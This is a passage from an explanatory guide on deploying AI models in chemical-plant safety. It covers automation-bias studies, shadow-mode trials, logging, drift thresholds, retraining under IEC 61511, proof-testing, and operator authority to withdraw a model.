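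Explaining a system's advice may not help people reject it when it is wrong. In a manoeuvring task reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed 57% of wrong recommendations and 75% of right ones, and making the system more transparent made no significant difference. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that transparency helped with automation of individual components, but they could not repeat this result with automation that carried out procedures.

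Making the advice easy to check seems more promising. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct errors when correcting them took extra effort. The reactor's temperature, coolant flow and stirring torque should therefore appear beside the model's warning.

People also reject good advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice 9.0% of the time and US military cadets 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. The task did not involve process plants, so the exact rates may not transfer. Still, the result is another reason not to require an operator's approval before a model can trigger a shutdown.

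### Taking over when automation fails

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 56 students the life-support task with one of three aids or none. The aids improved performance and reduced workload. But students with the most automated aid, which carried out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis, had problems when they had to return to manual control.

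More automation helps while it works and makes things worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the effect among licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale control room simulator. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and did not handle failures measurably worse.

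Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment included a valve failure but no failure of the automated aid. They also questioned how the study measured awareness and whether eight crews per condition were enough to detect a difference. Their own evidence is an analysis of 18 studies, few of which involved professional operators in realistic settings. The objection about the aid is persuasive, because plant managers most need to know what operators do when the model is wrong. The nuclear result is still a good reason not to assume that trained crews behave like students.

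### Can an aid help during an alarm flood?

The best argument for an AI aid is that people struggle to manage alarms without one. In an alarm flood, dozens of alarms may arrive within minutes. *Fault management in supervisory control* found that false alarms made 39 maritime students slower to solve problems, and that the students tended to deal with connected disturbances one at a time. An aid that identified the common cause could save minutes.

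Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested this on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, worked in four groups:

1. basic alarms and paper procedures;
2. prioritised alarms;
3. prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures;
4. all of these plus an AI aid that detected faults early and suggested steps.

In the two simpler scenarios, the group with the AI aid recovered faster than the group that had everything except the aid. In the third, a cooling failure with an alarm flood, the aid made no significant difference to the error rate. Ordinary alarm prioritisation reduced errors in the flood (p = 0.034), but this was one of 31 comparisons between the same two groups, so the result is only suggestive.

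*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a related analysis of 47 participants on the same simulator, found that people with the aid had a lower workload and responded faster. The plant recovered about equally well in both groups. The abstract says that the aid increased situational awareness, but the detailed comparison shows lower awareness and worse overall performance with it. The paper also cites a more favourable experiment, in which a support system reduced errors by 25% among 32 graduate students handling nuclear plant faults.

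An aid can clearly speed up simple recoveries, but the evidence that it helps in an alarm flood is weak. A plant should fix its alarm priorities first, because this is cheaper and doesn't need a learned model.

Less is known about the effect of years of reliance on AI. Respondents to the survey by Chambers and colleagues named over-reliance and loss of skills among the risks. HSE's ThinkSHARP project is now investigating cognitive offloading, or leaving part of one's thinking to a tool, in major hazard industries. The UK's AI Security Institute funds the project, and an anonymous survey of engineers and safety professionals closed on 17 April 2026, according to a bulletin from HSE (2026). The project also planned interviews, but no results appear to be public yet. The survey can show how people think AI affects their work, but not how well they would perform without it.

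### Shadow mode before authority

In shadow mode, the trial described earlier, a model runs on live data but can't act. *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* (Shah, 2026) recommends a limited pilot with a clearly defined task and an accountable owner, expanded only after an evaluation. Published advice rarely includes numbers for a shutdown model, so the criteria and thresholds from here on are illustrative.

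For a trip-only model on the reactor, the team might write this criterion before the trial starts:

- no false trips in three plant-years, the length worked out earlier for a limit of one a year;
- at least ten start-ups in that period, and every product grade;
- a correct response to every real demand, however few there are;
- no change to the model during the trial.

If the model would have caused one false trip, the trial must last 4.7 plant-years to support the same limit. A plant that claims a risk reduction factor of 10 for the model also needs the 29 representative demands discussed earlier, and shadow mode is unlikely to supply them.

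Showing operators the model's output is the easiest way to spoil the trial. If they cut the feed at every warning, nobody can tell which warnings were false. The team should hide the output at first, then add a separate period in which the model advises operators. Another mistake is to retrain the model halfway through and keep the old count. This shows up in the records as a change of version number.

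Shadow mode is much less informative for a learned controller. It records the set points the controller would have chosen, but not how the plant would have responded to them. A controller therefore also needs simulation and a supervised trial within narrow limits.

### Records that engineers can replay

Each record should contain the model's exact inputs, output and version, the time, the state of the conventional trip, and anything the operator did. Storage is no obstacle, because fifty readings a second at four bytes each come to about 6.3 gigabytes a year.

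A common mistake would be to save the plant's historical data, which software may have averaged or compressed, instead of the values the model received. Engineers can detect this by running a day's records through the same version of the model each month. If a fixed neural network doesn't reproduce its original decisions, either the records or the software is wrong. A language-model agent may make different decisions from the same records even when nothing is wrong, which makes its decisions harder to investigate after an accident.

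Someone also has to read the records. To guard against automation bias, Shah advises giving reviewers a manageable workload and the evidence behind each flag. A reviewer who approves 200 flags in an hour is probably not checking them properly.

### Drift and when to return to conventional control

A plant needs a fast and a slow check for drift, the gradual change that makes a model's training outdated. The fast check compares each reading with the range in the training data. If the coolant temperature stays outside that range for a minute, a learned controller loses authority and the basic process control system returns to its conventional set points, using the automatic fallback described earlier.

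The slow check is meant to detect changes within the normal range. Suppose that in shadow mode the trip-only model's score rose halfway to its trip level about twice a month, at random. Seven or more such rises in a month would happen by chance about once in 18 years, so seven is a reasonable threshold for withdrawing the model and investigating. If the true rate rose to eight a month, the check would have about a 69% chance of detecting the change in the first month.

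Drift that makes the model warn less often is more dangerous and harder to notice. A month with no warnings would happen by chance about one time in seven, so it is weak evidence of drift. Three such months in a row would happen by chance only about one time in 400. The plant should therefore investigate a long period without warnings as well as a burst of them.

A threshold can also fail if staff keep moving its baseline. If they compare each month's score only with the previous month's, the score could drift a long way without ever triggering the check. They should always compare it with the original validation data, and any change to that baseline should need the same approval as a change to the model.

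### Retraining as a modification

Retraining a model is a modification under IEC 61511, even if the code stays the same. The IET recommends strict tracking of versions and changes (configuration control) for data, algorithms, third-party libraries and AI tools, as well as for hardware and ordinary software.

For the reactor, engineers would first state why they want a new version and which hazards it could affect. They would then run the old and new versions on every recorded and simulated demand and examine each case where the decisions differ. An independent assessor would review the results, and the new version would run in shadow mode while the old one stayed in service. The old version should remain available in case engineers have to remove the new one.

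The shadow trial limits how often a plant can retrain its model. A single reactor needs three years to complete the trial, so a team that retrained every year would never finish one. Running the trial on several similar reactors at once would shorten it, if they had enough start-ups.

The most likely mistake is to retrain the model on demands it missed and then test it on the same demands. The new version would look much better even if it were no better at recognising other demands. A large gap between its results on old cases and on cases the developers have never seen would reveal the problem.

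### Proof-testing a model

A trip-only model's relay, wiring and valve still need a conventional proof test for hidden hardware faults. Technicians can force the model's output to "trip" and time the valve. They should also check that the installed model is identical to the validated version, and replay a fixed set of demands to confirm that its outputs have not changed.

Replaying demands through the software bypasses the transmitters. If a technician replaced a transmitter with one with a different measuring range, the replay would still pass, but the model would receive wrong pressures in service. The test must also apply known pressures and temperatures to the real sensors and compare them with the values that reach the model.

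Testing more often doesn't make a frozen model more reliable, because its errors don't come from wear. Replaying a fixed set of test cases can reveal a corrupted file but not a hazard the model never learned to recognise. Engineers should add new cases each year, from incidents at other plants as well as simulations, and treat any miss as evidence against the original reliability claim.

Operators need testing too. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) notes that IEC 61511 requires the design, analysis and validation of safety systems to include the operator's role. Drills should include a deliberately wrong diagnosis from the model and a sudden loss of the model. If operators handle an emergency well only when the model is working, the plant should not count them as a separate safeguard.

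### Who may bypass, reset or withdraw the model

It should be much easier to take authority away from a model than to give it back.

| Action | Who may do it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Any control room operator | At once, without permission |
| Restore the model | The shift supervisor and the engineer responsible for the model, together | After they establish why the operator withdrew it |
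| Bypass the conventional trip | People authorised under the existing procedure | With a time limit, and never on the model's advice alone |
| Reset a trip | An operator | After checking the cause |
| Change the model or its thresholds | The engineer responsible for functional safety | Through the modification procedure |

The model should have no connection that lets it do any of these. An operator should be free to withdraw the model at once, even if the plant claims risk reduction for it. If the plant does claim risk reduction, the compensating measures described earlier apply when the model is withdrawn.

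Operators may withdraw a model after a false alarm and never restore it. Its hours out of service will then keep growing, so the plant should set a limit, perhaps three days, after which a manager has to decide whether to repair the model or remove it for good. The limit is worth enforcing, because the Buncefield fuel depot ran a busy tank for at least nine months without its high-level switch.

The opposite failure occurs when an operator is afraid to withdraw the model because production may suffer. Drills in which the model gives a wrong diagnosis can reveal this. Managers should also promise in writing not to penalise anyone for a needless withdrawal, and keep that promise even when a withdrawal proves expensive.
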